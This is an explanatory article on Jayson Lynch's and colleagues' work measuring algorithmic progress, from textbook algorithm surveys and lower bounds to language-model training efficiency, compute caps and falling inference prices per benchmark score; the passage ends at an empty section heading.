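# Jayson Lynch on measuring algorithmic progress and its implications for AI

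## Jayson Lynch and the measurement of textbook algorithms

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, and most problems can be solved by several. A computer can sort a million names by comparing every name with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which repeatedly splits the list in half, sorts the pieces and merges them back together, needs about 20 million. When better methods, rather than better hardware, reduce the computation needed to reach the same result, researchers call it algorithmic progress.

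Better methods let an AI developer match last year's performance with a fraction of the computing power. Forecasts of AI therefore depend on estimates of how fast this progress is, as do rules that single out AI models by the computing power that went into them. Jayson Lynch, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has helped produce several such estimates.

Before measuring algorithmic progress, Lynch studied which problems computers cannot solve efficiently. *A framework for proving the computational intractability of motion planning problems* (Lynch, 2020), a doctoral thesis supervised by Erik Demaine at MIT, is about agents that move through a network of "gadgets", parts of the environment that change only when an agent passes through them. The framework yields proofs that many puzzles and video games, including Super Mario 64, are in general at least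 as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Lynch is now Head of Algorithms (MIT FutureTech) at FutureTech, a group directed by Neil Thompson in MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (MIT CSAIL, *Jayson Lynch*).

The group's measurements start from *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021). Thompson conceived the project, and Yash Sherry gathered and analysed the data. Lynch was not an author, but readers could easily assume otherwise, because Lynch presented the results at the 2024 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and Gill's (2024) account of that talk, *CCC @ AAAS*, credits the survey to "Dr. Lynch and their team". Lynch co-wrote several of the sequels.

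### How Sherry and Thompson counted progress

In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. The council cited only one example, progress in linear programming, which is the problem of finding the best plan under linear constraints. Sherry and Thompson wanted to know whether the claim held in general, so they needed a sample that had not been chosen for its success.

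They drew up a list of 11 subfields from the syllabuses of 20 leading universities. For each subfield, they took one textbook per decade since the 1960s (57 in all, since some subfields are too young to have early ones) and selected the problems the textbooks treated as important. They then traced each problem's history through more than 1,137 research papers. This gave 113 algorithm families, each containing all the algorithms that solve one problem, about eight per family. They counted only exact algorithms with guaranteed answers and excluded methods that spread the same work over many processors.

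The yardstick is worst-case time complexity: how the number of steps an algorithm may need grows with the size n of its input. An algorithm that needs at most some constant times n² steps has complexity O(n²). For an old algorithm i and a new algorithm j, the improvement is a ratio, and the yearly rate spreads that ratio over t years:

Improvement = Operations_i(n) / Operations_j(n)

Yearly improvement = (Operations_i(n) / Operations_j(n))^(1/t) − 1

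The maximum-subarray problem, a good worked example, is to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum in a list of positive and negative numbers. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a brute-force solution that adds up every possible stretch from scratch, which takes on the order of n³ steps. Grenander soon cut this to n², Michael Shamos cut it to n log n, and in 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that takes n. For a list of a million numbers, the count fell from 10^18 steps to 10^12, then to about 20 million, then to one million, a trillionfold improvement overall. No algorithm can do better than n, because it has to read every number at least once.

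In the talk that Gill reports, Lynch compared this trillion-fold gain with a hardware gain of about 30,000-fold over 30 years. The two are much closer as yearly rates, at about 93% for the algorithm over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019 and about 41% for hardware. But the algorithm's whole gain came in the first five of those years, with none since. An average rate therefore describes the actual progress of an algorithm family much less well than that of chips, which improved fairly smoothly.

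Across all families, the answer depends heavily on the size of the problem:

| Problem size n | Median family's yearly improvement | Families improving faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Rates of improvement varied widely around the median. Just under half of the families barely improved, even on large problems, while another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because someone replaced an exponential-time algorithm with a polynomial-time one. MIT News' *How quickly do algorithms improve?* compares an exponential problem to a combination lock. Trying every setting is easy with one dial but hopeless with fifty, and no plausible improvement in hardware changes that. If a new algorithm only moved a problem from one impractically long running time to another, Sherry and Thompson scored the gain as zero.

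A better complexity class helps more as the problem size n grows. In nearest-neighbour search (finding the stored item most similar to a given one), algorithmic progress has brought a 15-fold improvement for a hundred items and about a 4-million-fold improvement for a hundred million. For the median algorithm family, algorithmic improvement overtakes hardware improvement only at around a trillion data points. So the council's claim holds for some problems and for big data, but not for the typical problem of moderate size.

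O-notation drops constants, so an algorithm that takes 1,000n steps and one that takes 2n steps are both O(n). If clever algorithms tend to have bigger constants, the measured gains are too large. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing actual step counts, constants included, from the published pseudocode. They managed this for the first and last algorithms in 65% of families, and the gains were nearly identical to those measured with O-notation. This is reassuring for most of the sample but less so for the other 35%, because the most intricate algorithms are probably both the ones whose steps are hardest to count and the most likely to have huge constants, as Sherry and Thompson acknowledge.

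### Memory, and the Algorithm Wiki

Computation takes memory as well as processing steps. Processors have sped up faster than the memory that feeds them, so many programs spend their time waiting for data, a problem engineers call the memory wall. In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) returned to the same problems and measured working memory, the space an algorithm needs beyond its input and output. The later studies have 118 families because clearing up some ambiguous classifications added five. Rome, Lynch and colleagues had to derive most of the memory figures themselves, since only 14% of the papers that introduced an algorithm included an analysis of its memory use.

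Memory use has not improved in nearly 80% of families since their first algorithm. In 84% of families, the best known algorithm needs working memory that grows no faster than the input, so there was often little to gain. The improvements that did occur outpaced those in the access speed of memory chips, which by the study's estimate has risen only 3% a year since 2000.

Speed and memory can also conflict. Shamos's maximum-subarray method was faster than Grenander's but used more memory, and programmers had to choose between them until Kadane's beat both. Rome and colleagues find that 17% of families have such a trade-off today, and the share has slowly risen.

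The data behind these studies is public. The Algorithm Wiki sorts algorithms by domain, family and variation, and its entries give the problem's definition, a complexity analysis and academic references. Visitors can browse diagrams of which problems reduce to which, and export the dataset. Its contributors include the complexity theorists Ryan Williams and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, and Rome and colleagues thank Andrew Lucas for helping to design and maintain it. A second version, on MIT's own servers, also lists "lower bound hypotheses", unproved assumptions that matter a good deal in judging how much progress is left.

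### How much room is left

Progress on textbook algorithms has been slowing for decades. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families then known, by Sherry and Thompson's count. In the 2010s the figure was 7%, according to Emily Liu's 2021 master's thesis, *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, which Thompson supervised. Liu's explanation is that many algorithms cannot be improved further.

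The argument depends on lower bounds, which are proofs that no algorithm for a problem can use fewer than a certain number of steps. For example, a list of n items has n! possible orders (n × (n−1) × … × 1), and a sorting algorithm must find the right one. Each comparison has two outcomes, so in the worst case it rules out at most half of the remaining orders. Getting from n! orders down to one therefore takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which grows like n log n. Merge sort already achieves that, so no comparison sort can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Liu looked for the best known lower bound for each of the 113 families and found that 64% had an algorithm that matched it.

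Lynch gave this figure as 65% in the 2024 talk and, in Gill's account, called it "a huge triumph for computer science" that may also mean progress is slowing down. But Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) put the share at around half in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, citing the same work by Liu.

The most likely reason for the gap is the treatment of conjectures. Of Liu's optimal families, 50 have polynomial running times, like sorting. The other 22 are problems such as the Traveling Salesman Problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops. For these, the best known algorithm takes exponential time, and most of the matching lower bounds hold only if P ≠ NP. Nearly everyone in the field believes this conjecture, which says that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it. 15% of Liu's lower bounds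 rest on it or a stronger conjecture. Subtracting these from 64% leaves 49%. This explanation is an inference from Liu's counts, but the arithmetic fits well.

It also shows that an "optimal" algorithm can be fast or impractically slow. Sorting algorithms are optimal and fast, but if the conjecture is right, even an optimal algorithm for the Traveling Salesman Problem will always be too slow to solve large cases exactly.

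Among the families still open, Liu could list only trivial lower bounds for matrix multiplication and linear programming, based on the fact that an algorithm must at least read its input. The schoolbook way to multiply two N-by-N matrices takes about N³ steps, and by 2021 decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. Reading the matrices takes about N² steps, so there was still a gap between the fastest known algorithm and the best proven lower bound. Such a gap can mean that a faster algorithm exists but hasn't been found, or only that nobody has proved that none exists.

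Exhaustion probably explains much of the slowdown but not all of it. Besides the optimal families, Liu puts another 15% within a factor smaller than n of their lower bound, which leaves about a fifth with a wider gap. For those, another of Sherry and Thompson's suggestions may fit better, namely that researchers had already found the easy improvements and the remaining ones are harder to find.

A better exponent does not necessarily make programs faster. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, going from an exponent of 3 to 2.37 saves a factor of about 330 in theory. That would transform AI, since training a language model consists mostly of multiplying matrices. But the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 and its successors have such large constant factors that Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation of any of them.

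### Approximation, and a doubt about deep learning

Lynch pointed out in the talk that accepting a slightly wrong answer is a way around lower bounds for exact algorithms. Solving one Traveling Salesman instance with 85,900 stops exactly took 136 years of processor time. An approximate algorithm can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

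Li and colleagues studied the same 118 problems and found that approximation has brought a significant speed-up for only about 20% of them, but the gains are concentrated where they are most useful. Between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard problems (the class that includes the Traveling Salesman problem) drop from exponential to polynomial time. The share of all problems solvable in linear time rises from 35% to 43%, which matters for very large datasets.

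The paper then argues that many functions learned by neural networks will lack performance guarantees and could be "intrinsically less robust" than the algorithms they replace. A network of a given size performs a fixed number of calculations per answer, or a multiple of that if it reasons at length. Complexity theory shows that a fixed number of calculations is not enough to solve many problems exactly at every input size, so on those problems the network must be approximating, and few textbook problems have approximation algorithms with performance guarantees.

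The first half of this is sound, but the step from few known approximations to unreliable networks is weak. We often can't tell much from a missing approximation algorithm about whether approximation is possible. Sixty of the 118 problems have none, in some cases because nobody was interested enough to look for one, and in others because the answer is yes or no and can't be nearly right. Many of the rest already have fast exact algorithms, so approximation could hardly speed them up. Proofs that a problem cannot be approximated would be much better evidence, and Li and colleagues name a systematic study of such proofs as future work.

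The sample is also a problem. The authors say their inference holds only if textbook problems are representative of what people want solved, and for deep learning they probably are not. Sherry and Thompson left out tasks without exact answers, such as finding the edges in an image, and neural networks became known for their success on those tasks. Guarantees also concern the worst possible input, so a network can do well on nearly every input it receives in practice and still have no guarantee. And a language model that writes and runs a sorting program is not approximating sorting at all.

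The remaining claim is narrower but still useful. Someone who replaces an exact algorithm with a trained network gives up a proof of correctness and relies instead on the network's track record, which is least informative for unusual or adversarial inputs.

### From steps to loss

Language models need a different measure, because "write good text" has no exact answer and no worst case to analyse. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, often many billions of numbers, until it predicts text well. Inference means running the trained model to get answers. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training or inference takes. The standard measure of prediction quality is loss, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the word that actually comes next.

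Loss falls as training compute grows, and it does so regularly enough that researchers fit a formula to it, known as a scaling law:

L = L0 + A·C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, L0 is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants fitted to experiments. The exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows, and it is usually small. If α were 0.05, doubling the compute would shrink the removable part of the loss by about 3%, and halving that part would take a million times as much compute.

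Researchers who have such a curve for each of two training methods can compute the same kind of ratio that Sherry and Thompson used. They choose a level of loss, read off how much compute the old method and the new one need to reach it, and divide. If the two curves differ in α, the ratio changes with the size of the training run, much as the gain in nearest-neighbour search changes with n.

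## How much more efficient language-model training has become

The best-known estimate of this ratio comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation Epoch AI with Thompson among the co-authors. The paper estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every 8 months since 2012.

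Ho and colleagues collected published results for more than 200 language models, rather than retraining old ones, and fitted a modified scaling law to them, as MIT CSAIL describes. An ordinary scaling law predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and the amount of text it trained on. The modified law also includes the year, so a parameter or a word of text can count for more in 2020 than in 2015. If a newer model predicts text better than an older one with the same size and amount of training text, they attribute the difference to better algorithms. The data are noisy, and the 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months.

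Halving every 8 months means an efficiency gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.83×, per year. Later work quotes a total gain of 22,000× for 2012 to 2023, but compounding at this rate would reach 22,000× in about 9.6 years and give about 93,000× over the full 11 years.

Whitfill's *Note on selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* (2025) points out a problem with estimating progress from published models. Developers choose how much compute to use, and they may use more when they know their methods are good. The data don't record how good the methods are, so the estimated effect of compute can include some of the effect of better methods. Adding more published models would not fix this, but experiments that deliberately vary the methods would avoid it.

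### Removing one improvement at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports such experiments. Hans Gundlach led the project and designed and ran the experiments, and Lynch is credited with advising, figure design and editing.

The researchers started with a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design on which today's language models are built. They replaced one component at a time with an older one and measured how many times as much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest level that every variant could reach. This factor is the modern component's compute-equivalent gain.

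| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer, not after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, in place of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler rescaling formula | 1.09× |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | under 1.05× |

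Multiplying such gains overstates their joint effect. Undoing four of the changes together reduced efficiency by a factor of 1.33, not the 3.55 predicted by multiplying their separate effects. From a pre-2017 network to the modern Transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but the measured gain is 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so swapping only the engine makes modern engines look more important than they are.

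For changes they did not test, they used rough estimates from other studies of 2× for mixture of experts (a design in which only some of the network's parts work on each piece of text), 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers, which split text into units for the model. Even with these gains, the total is about 76×, 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

### Why the gain grows with compute

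Most of the missing progress could come from improvements that save more compute at larger scale. The paper therefore replaces the single number with a gain function f(C), which gives the gain at compute C. A model trained with the new method needs only C/f(C) compute to perform as well as one trained with the old method and compute C.

The team trained a series of Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of similar size, on the same web text. The LSTM, the standard network for language before the Transformer, reads text one piece at a time while updating an internal memory. The team then subtracted the irreducible loss L0, which they put at 1.9, and fitted a power law to each series. The scaling exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one, so the switch to Transformers raised the exponent much more than later improvements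 did.

Suppose the removable loss is A·C^(−a) for the LSTM and B·C^(−b) for the Transformer. By definition, the Transformer matches the LSTM when its compute is C/f(C):

B·(C/f(C))^(−b) = A·C^(−a)

Solving for f(C) gives:

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

With exponents a = 0.067 and b = 0.089, the gain grows roughly as the fourth root of compute, C, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.8. If the exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every level of compute.

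The second scale-dependent improvement is in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the amount of text, so on a fixed budget, a larger model leaves less compute for text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, recommended putting most of any increase into model size. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that text should grow about as fast as the model, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text, while the Chinchilla formula gives 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text. The difference grows with the budget, so following Kaplan's rule wastes more compute at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching rules using the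 published Chinchilla formula and did not train models to check it.

They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the training budget they use for 2023:

| Source of the gain | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes with a constant gain, chiefly mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

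The shares are measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. These figures are revised from the first version of the paper, which had a total of 6,930×. Gundlach and colleagues also give that earlier total in their abstract for a 2026 machine-learning conference.

The revised total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×, and the paper suggests that data selection, tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the gap. But its yearly rate of 2.1× is spread over 11 years, and Ho and colleagues' rate would give 93,000× over the same period, about 28 times the revised total. The yearly rates are easier to compare. At 2.1× a year, compute requirements halve about every 11 months, which is slower than Ho and colleagues' estimate of 8 months but within their confidence interval.

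The two studies disagree much more about small models. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, a training run of 10^16 FLOP may have gained only about 20× in efficiency from all this progress, less than the 32× they attribute to a decade of better hardware.

### The rate depends on the baseline

If the gain changes with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method serves as the baseline. For example, a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers might differ only in their training compute, which rises every year. Their compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2× when measured against Transformers without mixture of experts. The algorithm is the same throughout, so the 63% comes from more training compute, which increases the advantage of the switch from LSTMs to Transformers that developers made years earlier.

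Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, concludes that the 8-month figure is mostly an artifact of method. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and afterwards changed only the amount of compute, a fit that allows for steady progress over time would still find such progress, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew with compute. The differences between the studies are consistent with this argument. Ho and colleagues valued the Transformer at almost two years of ordinary progress, or roughly 7× at their rate, while Gundlach and colleagues' curves give 352× at 2023 budgets.

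The estimated gain also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. The paper's total takes 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the Transformer's budget, and an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much to match it. If 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is instead the LSTM's budget, as in the formal definition of f(C), the published curves give a gain of only about 230× for the same two changes. Both numbers are correct, but the larger one assumes an LSTM trained with far more compute than anyone has used for one.

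### Testing the extrapolation

The largest experiments used around 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves by a factor of roughly 100,000, and small errors in the exponents matter a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. That range includes 22,000×, so the shortfall is weak evidence that any particular innovation is missing. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the progress across that range.

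The statistical error in the fitted exponents is much smaller than 25% of that difference. Poor tuning of the LSTMs is a bigger worry. The team searched for good learning rates for each design and found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a one-layer one. But researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and very few have tried to scale LSTMs. The paper acknowledges that better settings for large LSTMs could shrink the gain. However, the team trained the models on passages of only 128 tokens (words or parts of words), and the Transformer's advantage may well be larger on long documents. Byrnes counts the methods that made long inputs practical as an important kind of progress that nobody has quantified well.

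Mixture of experts may be another scale-dependent improvement. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites one estimate of a 7× gain at 10^22 FLOP and another of 20× at 10^20. In both, the gain keeps growing with compute. Using 7× instead of 2× would raise the 2023 total to nearly 12,000×, which could account for much of the missing efficiency gain.

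Results from the nanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model as fast as possible, suggest that the other small changes are also worth more in larger models. The contest's model has 124 million parameters, and contestants have made its training more than ten times as efficient, using many of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested on a model with 3.6 million. The comparison is loose because the contest measures time, not FLOP. For example, according to Byrnes, updating a software library once made the training 9% faster. The slight difference between the old and modern Transformers' exponents implies a gain that grows by only about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute, which is far too little to explain the contest's results.

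This evidence supports the qualitative finding much better than it supports the figure of 3,360×. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale even within the range the team measured, but its size by 2023 is still a guess, uncertain by roughly a factor of ten.

### Better data and broader measures

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. This is a serious omission, because Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that data was the larger source of progress between 2019 and 2025. They combined each year's publicly known training recipe with each year's public datasets, and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different text. Better data increased compute efficiency 12-fold, and better models increased it 3.7-fold.

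The two gains were mostly independent, so it is reasonable to multiply them. The combined gain is about 44× in six years, equivalent to halving the required compute every 13 months. The study's starting point, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, so the results are compatible with the Transformer having been important. The 3.7× gain from model improvements agrees fairly well with Byrnes's guess of less than 10× since 2018, which excludes the Transformer itself and its proper tuning.

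Data may matter less for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, while strict filtering can leave a large model without enough text to train on. They also think efficiency is the wrong measure of much of the work on models, because the main benefit of that work was to make very large training runs possible.

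In *AI software progress*, Epoch AI now counts data quality and training techniques, as well as algorithms in the narrow sense, whenever they let a model reach the same capabilities with less computation. Broader definitions can give much higher rates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fits a trend to the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and estimates a gain of 16× to 60× a year. Capability scores also reflect what developers do after a model has learned to predict text, and a small model can learn from the output of a larger one whose computation is not counted in the small model's training compute. So this estimate and the 2.1× can both be roughly right, because they measure different things.

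### The faster fall in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI published the loss of the company's models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted trend lines to the released models' loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. This loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

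If compute grows steadily, a scaling law predicts that the yearly fall in loss should shrink, not grow, because each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of a smaller removable loss. So either compute grew much faster or OpenAI's methods improved sharply, or both. The loss figures alone can't separate the two, since calculating a compute-equivalent gain requires knowing how much compute each model used.

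One plausible explanation, which gw (2026) argues for in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. This fits the older part of the curve. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurement, because OpenAI changed tokenizers along the way and the test sample is small.

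If gw is right, the jump is partly a delayed gain, and extending the new trend line would be a mistake. A delayed gain would also fit Gundlach and colleagues' expectation that algorithmic progress comes in bursts. But a single company's curve without compute figures is weak evidence for any general rate.

### Forecasts and limits on compute

Many AI forecasts estimate "effective compute" by multiplying a growing supply of compute by a separate, steady rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the two are linked. If most efficiency gains depend on scale, a shortage of energy or chips, or a legal limit on training runs, would also slow algorithmic progress. Good ideas would also be harder to find, because a method that helps only in large runs can look mediocre or even harmful in a small test. Developers with large budgets benefit most from this kind of progress, so smaller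 ones may find it harder to catch up.

Regulators who cap training compute need to know how quickly better algorithms would undermine the cap. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement whose drafters assume a gain of 3× a year and conclude that governments would have to restrict algorithmic research too. Using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought estimates that with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months. Over five years, a gain of 3× a year would multiply the effective compute of a capped run by 243, while doubling every 13 months would multiply it by about 25. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the one-time switch to Transformers.

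The same reasoning counts against plans that let training runs grow while holding algorithms back, because larger runs would make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. It is weaker evidence about what researchers might still discover. Forethought adds that larger training runs may allow kinds of improvement to which past experience is no guide, so algorithms could improve faster at a fixed but much higher level of compute than they have in the past.

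A related dispute is about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without more hardware. If past algorithmic progress needed growing compute, an explosion looks less likely. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably compare new methods with ones only a few months old. Their estimates would then contain little of the growth that comes from using LSTMs as a baseline. This is a good answer for forecasts based on the companies' internal figures, but not for those based on Ho and colleagues' trend.

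Better fine-tuning, or training on a stronger model's output, can also weaken caps on compute. Either can make a model more capable without improving its pretraining loss, so no estimate based on loss can measure the effect. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and pass each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss would account for better pretraining algorithms automatically. But pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan, now writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, points this out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he publishes that company's loss curve in turn.

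## What a benchmark score costs, and the EnigmaEval puzzles

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Scores reflect reinforcement learning and everything else developers do to a model after pretraining. Lynch has worked on what it costs to reach a given score and on EnigmaEval, a benchmark of very hard puzzles.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimate how fast the price of a given benchmark score falls, and infer from it how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed for inference. A developer pays to train a model once, but somebody pays for inference every time the model answers. The team first released the paper in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026.

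### From token prices to the price of a score

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, with separate prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes. The firm Artificial Analysis publishes these prices, and the team used the Internet Archive's copies of its site to recover prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the lowest price for each model by the number of tokens it used on each benchmark, as recorded by Epoch AI. Token counts matter because reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so they can be cheap per token and still expensive per question.

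The largest sample, 138 prices for 93 models, is for GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The team also used a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for which they had only 21 prices.

They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(price) = β0 + β1·logit(score) + β2·t

Here t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 68%. The coefficient β1 measures how much more a better score costs, and β2 measures how the price of the same score changes over time. If β2 is −1.67, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

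For the main results, the team dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, because a buyer who cares only about those two things would never choose it. The table shows the yearly fall in price with and without this restriction, and 90% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Benchmark and models | Unbeaten models only | All models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, all | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 3.8× (2.1–6.8) |
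| GPQA-Diamond, open-weight | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 1.2× (0.6–2.4) |
| AIME, all | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 7.0× (3.7–13.2) |
| AIME, open-weight | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 2.7× (1.4–5.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified, all | 4.7× (0.7–32.2) | 1.6× (0.4–6.9) |

If the cost falls by a factor of 5.3 each year, a score that costs $1,000 today would cost about $190 in a year and $36 in two. The SWE-bench figures are too uncertain to show whether costs fell at all.

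### From prices to algorithms

Prices can fall because methods improve, hardware gets cheaper or sellers accept smaller profits. To remove the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Many companies can host the same model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Among these models, the price of reaching a given score on GPQA-Diamond fell 4.6× a year. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they estimated algorithmic progress at 3.2× a year (1.5 to 6.8) on GPQA-Diamond and 3.3× on AIME.

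The hardware adjustment contains a small error. It relies on Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024), which means a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year and the same computation costs about 23% less. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied by 0.7, as if the cost fell by 30%. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives about 3.5×.

Epoch AI now finds that AI chip performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, which would bring the estimate back down to 3.1×. Almost all of that growth came after mid-2024, when performance per dollar roughly doubled each year, and most of the price data come from the same period. Dividing by two instead would give 2.3×. That is probably too low, since new chips take time to replace old ones in data centres, but anything from about 2.3× to 3.5× seems defensible based on hardware alone.

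The restriction to unbeaten models matters much more. Without it, open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond show no clear algorithmic gain after the hardware adjustment. The estimate is 0.85× (0.43 to 1.70), and a value below 1 means that efficiency got worse. Gundlach and colleagues explain that developers also care about things like speed, so a model that is poor value on one benchmark may be good value overall. This is reasonable, but the restriction also biases the result. A model stays in the sample only if no earlier model beats it, so the earliest model always stays, and later ones are compared with more models. Because this test gets stricter over time, prices would seem to fall even if the average new model were no better value than the average old one.

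Buyers benefit when the best offer improves, so the restricted figure fairly measures what a careful shopper gains. It is weaker evidence about algorithms, because the host with the best offer might be selling at a loss.

Developers can also make inference cheaper by spending more on training, such as by training a small model for longer than usual or on a larger model's answers (distillation). Gundlach and colleagues deliberately define algorithmic progress broadly enough to include distillation, but some of the saving is then a cost moved from inference to training. This makes it hard to conclude much from the similarity between 3.2× and Ho and colleagues' 2.8× a year for training.

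### Why Epoch AI found much faster falls

In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance fell 9× to 900× a year, with a median of 50×. For example, the cheapest model that could match GPT-4 on GPQA-Diamond cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024.

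Gundlach and colleagues offer three reasons for their much lower figures: they count the tokens each model uses, they leave out the early years of the market, and they have far more models per benchmark. The first two don't explain the difference well. Cottier and colleagues excluded reasoning models, and when they checked the cost of whole benchmark runs, it had fallen about as fast as token prices. The largest gap among the six trends they checked was 200× against 400×. They found that prices fell faster after January 2024, with a median of 200× a year, so the early years can't have raised their estimate. Their data end in February 2025, though, and price falls may have slowed after that.

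A better explanation is probably that the two teams average over different things. Cottier and colleagues pick a score and track the cheapest model that reaches it, starting with the model that first set that score as a record. Record-setting models tend to be expensive, so the measurement starts when prices have the most room to fall. The price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA-Diamond fell from $6.00 to $0.18 in under eight months, a trend based on four models. Extending such a fall to a full year gives a price reduction by a factor in the hundreds.

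Gundlach and colleagues instead pool all scores, including low ones that were already cheap. When they split the GPQA-Diamond results by score, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band and 1.7 in the lowest. So a single yearly rate doesn't reliably show how soon a particular new ability will become affordable.

### Cheaper scores, more expensive models

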